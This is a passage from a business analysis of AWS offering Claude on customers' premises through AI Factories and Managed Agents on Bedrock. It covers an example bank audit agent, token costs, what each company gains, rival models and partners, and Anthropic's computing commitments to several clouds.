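2. Claude plans the work and writes a short program to search the access records.
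3. The program runs in the bank's own AWS account and returns the changes it finds.
4. Claude compares them with the list of authorized staff, looks up anything unclear and writes a report.

The bank sets the agent's permissions with the same AWS tool it uses for employees, and can set them separately for each agent and session. For example, it could let the audit agent read access records but not customers' accounts. AWS's logging services record what the agent does, so an auditor can check the agent's work as well as the bank's.

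In *AWS 联合 Anthropic 推出 Claude Managed Agents*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that the agent's inputs and outputs stay within AWS. The preview covers 14 AWS Regions in North America, South America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. The servers behind "the customer's own AWS account" are normally in one of these Regions, not on the customer's premises.

AWS charges nothing extra for the service itself, only for the Claude models and AWS resources that the agent uses. Those can still add up, because the model has to take in the history of the task at each step. If an agent takes 100 steps and reads an average of 50,000 tokens each time, it reads

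100 × 50,000 = 5,000,000 tokens.

At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $25, not counting what the agent writes. Reusing stored results can make this much cheaper. It's a good price for a day of an auditor's work, but too much for a question an ordinary search could answer.

Anthropic now sells Managed Agents in three forms: the Bedrock version, one on the Claude Platform, which Anthropic operates, and one that customers host themselves. The self-hosted version launched as a private beta, an early test for invited customers, according to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). A bank with an AI Factory would probably want to connect this version to its on-site Claude, but neither AWS nor Anthropic has announced that combination.

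In May, Anthropic promoted Claude Platform on AWS, the service it operates itself, with Managed Agents as one of the features. Seven months later, it has given AWS a version of Managed Agents to operate on Bedrock. Anthropic is therefore trusting AWS with more of its product than the model, even though this makes its own platform slightly less distinctive.

### What AWS gains

Claude gives customers a much better reason to buy an AI Factory. Before Claude was available, a bank might have questioned giving AWS a hall and several megawatts to run models it could download for free. The bank can't install Claude by itself.

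A customer that buys an AI Factory to use Claude also pays for chips, storage, networking and AWS's staff, probably for several years. On Amazon's October earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said that customers' data and applications in AWS create demand for AI, which then creates demand for ordinary servers and storage, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a report by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. AI Factories could create similar demand among customers that have kept their data out of the cloud.

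The offering may also help with AWS's shortage of capacity. Jassy said AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day, and that customers take up the capacity almost as soon as it is available. AI Factory customers supply their own buildings and power, so the offering lets AWS put more chips to work if those are what it lacks. If it is short of chips instead, each AI Factory uses some that AWS could sell just as easily through its cloud. Amazon hasn't said which shortage limits it more, and the answer could change from month to month.

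The direct income is probably small for now. Suppose 100 customers each installed ten of the 72-chip systems from the earlier cost estimate, at $700,000 a year for each system:

100 × 10 × $700,000 = $700 million a year.

That is less than 0.4 percent of AWS's current sales. AWS would charge more than the hardware costs, and one project the size of HUMAIN's in Saudi Arabia would raise that share considerably. But with ordinary banks and law firms, AI Factories are more useful to AWS for winning customers it would otherwise not have than for the revenue they bring in directly.

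Claude could become more important to the product next year. Jassy said Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. If that means selling the chips, a company with good engineers could buy them and run open-weight models without AWS operating anything. It still couldn't run Claude that way unless Anthropic changed its position on who may hold the weights.

When a new customer buys Claude through AWS, AWS earns money for running it, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic may also become more valuable. The companies haven't published how they divide the income from Claude in AI Factories.

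### What Anthropic gains

The deal lets Anthropic sell closed-weight models in buildings where it otherwise couldn't. Сизов, following TechCrunch, argues that this is a second reason for the deal, alongside Nitro v7, because AI Factories let Anthropic compete with open-weight models for the largest and most regulated corporate customers.

This argument is convincing for customers that chose an open-weight model only because Claude wasn't available on site, but less so for those with other reasons. A government that fears being cut off by a foreign supplier would still fear that with an AI Factory. Price is another reason to choose an open-weight model. In Knight's article, John Furrier, an analyst at theCUBE Research, says these models serve many specialized uses and let buyers avoid paying for premium models they don't need. Furrier's company is a paid media partner of re:Invent, but his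 point doesn't favor Anthropic. None of the three customers Amazon named has said publicly that it would otherwise have chosen an open-weight model.

Cloud companies have become a very important sales channel for Anthropic. Their marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, EconoTimes reports. With total revenue of $16.286 billion, that comes to

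0.48 × $16.286 billion ≈ $7.8 billion in six months.

This covers all the cloud companies, not just AWS. Anthropic said in April that more than 100,000 customers ran Claude on Bedrock. Working through AWS also means Anthropic doesn't need its own technicians to install liquid cooling in a city like Istanbul.

Concerns about privacy may already be reducing Anthropic's sales. Mowshowitz writes that its growth slowed in the third quarter and lists several likely reasons, including the data retention rules for Claude Fable, some unpopular versions of Opus and strong competition from OpenAI. AI Factories can help, but less than they first seem to, because Fable is the only model on the list that Anthropic restricts by country.

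Lauren Polansky, who works on products at Anthropic, told Albertson that the offering is "just the next step in meeting customers where they are". She also said that data security, privacy and safety "used to be in conflict with one another and now they're not." That second claim is too optimistic, because Anthropic's retention rule for Fable still conflicts with what some customers want. Even if these customers can store the text themselves, they want nobody to keep their prompts.

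Anthropic takes two main risks in return. It must trust AWS to protect its model weights in other companies' buildings. It also risks losing business to competitors, because AWS has the contract with the AI Factory customer and can sell that customer competing models on the same equipment. If a bank is unhappy with Claude, its developers can try another model in Bedrock within a day.

### AWS's other partners

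By some measures, Amazon has promised more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. In February 2026, it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and adding the rest if OpenAI met certain conditions. That compares with up to $33 billion for Anthropic, although Amazon's Anthropic shares are probably worth far more because it bought many of them early. OpenAI also agreed in November 2025 to spend $38 billion on AWS over seven years, and in February 2026 it added $100 billion over eight years.

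OpenAI was also prominent at re:Invent. Garman used the main keynote to announce that OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, was coming to Bedrock, according to クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026). Haranas's *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) says eligible customers in essential services can get $50,000 each in AWS credits. The $25 million total is enough for 500 of them. AWS also plans to use the model in AWS Continuum, its product for dealing with code vulnerabilities.

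The same week, AWS released its own competitor, Amazon Ergo. Haranas describes it as a model with 1.1 trillion parameters for long tasks, software engineering and agents, which are also the main uses for Claude Code and Managed Agents. It produces more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 chips in Bedrock. AWS can therefore offer Claude to a bank in an AI Factory, with an OpenAI model next to it and the open-weight Ergo as a backup that the bank controls itself.

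This fits Jassy's view of the market. He expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, and thinks most companies will use several of them, sometimes in one application. He also thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the virtual server business behind AWS's early growth. For that plan to work, AWS needs Claude to be available and popular, but not to dominate the market.

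### Anthropic's other clouds and chips

Anthropic calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". In the same April announcement, it described Claude as the only leading model available on the three largest clouds, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. It also said it spreads its work over a range of chips, including Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

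Anthropic's commitments to other suppliers are very large:

- *Google.* Anthropic has agreed to spend $200 billion on Google Cloud over five years, according to the investment site Parameter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has pledged up to $40 billion in investment and reportedly owns about 14 percent of Anthropic.
- *Microsoft.* Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure in November 2025, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in it.
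- *xAI.* Anthropic has a contract with Elon Musk's AI company for $1.25 billion of computing a month, according to press reports that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected before the full filing came out.

The yearly averages make "primary" look doubtful, since Google would get $40 billion a year and xAI $15 billion, compared with AWS's minimum of $11 billion. But Anthropic will probably exceed that minimum, and the Google figure comes from a weaker source than the S-1. "Primary" may also describe the kind of work Anthropic does at AWS more than the amount it pays.

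Sources disagree about the total size of Anthropic's computing commitments. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calls them a "$441 billion asterisk" on the business. The two figures probably differ in what they include, such as spending that depends on future conditions. AWS's $110 billion is 14 percent of the larger figure and 25 percent of the smaller one, so most of the money goes elsewhere either way.

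This protects Anthropic against trouble with any one supplier, but the company still can't easily do without either of its two largest. PitchBook (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest sources of revenue. If one of them pulled back, Anthropic could lose sales and an important shareholder's support at the same time. Anthropic also competes with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which its S-1 names as competitors, according to EconoTimes.

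Albertson rightly calls the AI Factory offering "a continued expansion" of the relationship. Amazon has invested more, Anthropic has committed more, and AWS now runs Claude in places where Anthropic never allowed it before. But the relationship is not becoming more exclusive, since Anthropic has been expanding its relationships with Google and Microsoft at the same time, and AWS has been expanding its relationship with OpenAI.

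### Is AWS the only provider of Claude on-premises?

AWS appears to be the only provider of on-premises Claude models for now. Google and Microsoft both sell Claude in their clouds and have products for customers' own data centers, but neither has announced Claude for those products. Anthropic's self-hosted Managed Agents let customers run the software around the model on-premises, but not Claude's weights.

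Amazon doesn't claim that its position is exclusive, and a company with an exclusive contract would usually want customers to know. The contract could still include a temporary head start that both sides keep private. AWS has had a head start before. When Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024, Anthropic gave AWS customers early access, for a limited time, to a feature that let them customize Claude with their own data.

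Technology could also give AWS a lead without any such clause. Garman said in the keynote that not even Amazon employees can access customers' data and that "No other cloud provider can make this claim." If Anthropic insists on protection like Nitro v7's, another provider would first have to build it and satisfy Anthropic that it works. Google may not be far behind, since Google employees have no remote connection for reading anything on the air-gapped version of Gemini. Garman's comparison is therefore fairer to make with ordinary clouds than with everything Google sells.

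Google is probably the most likely second provider. It has the equipment, already sells Claude alongside Gemini in its cloud, and owns part of Anthropic. It might still prefer to reserve its on-site product for Gemini, which has fewer rivals there. Microsoft would have to do more to offer Claude this way, since the on-site models it had announced by early 2026 were open-weight.

Anthropic has good reason to want a second provider, because it has avoided depending on one company almost everywhere else. It also has reason to wait, because it would have to check each new system for storing the weights in customers' buildings, and it hasn't yet seen how well the first one works. A customer that prefers Google or Microsoft could ask Anthropic about its plans before signing a multi-year contract with AWS.
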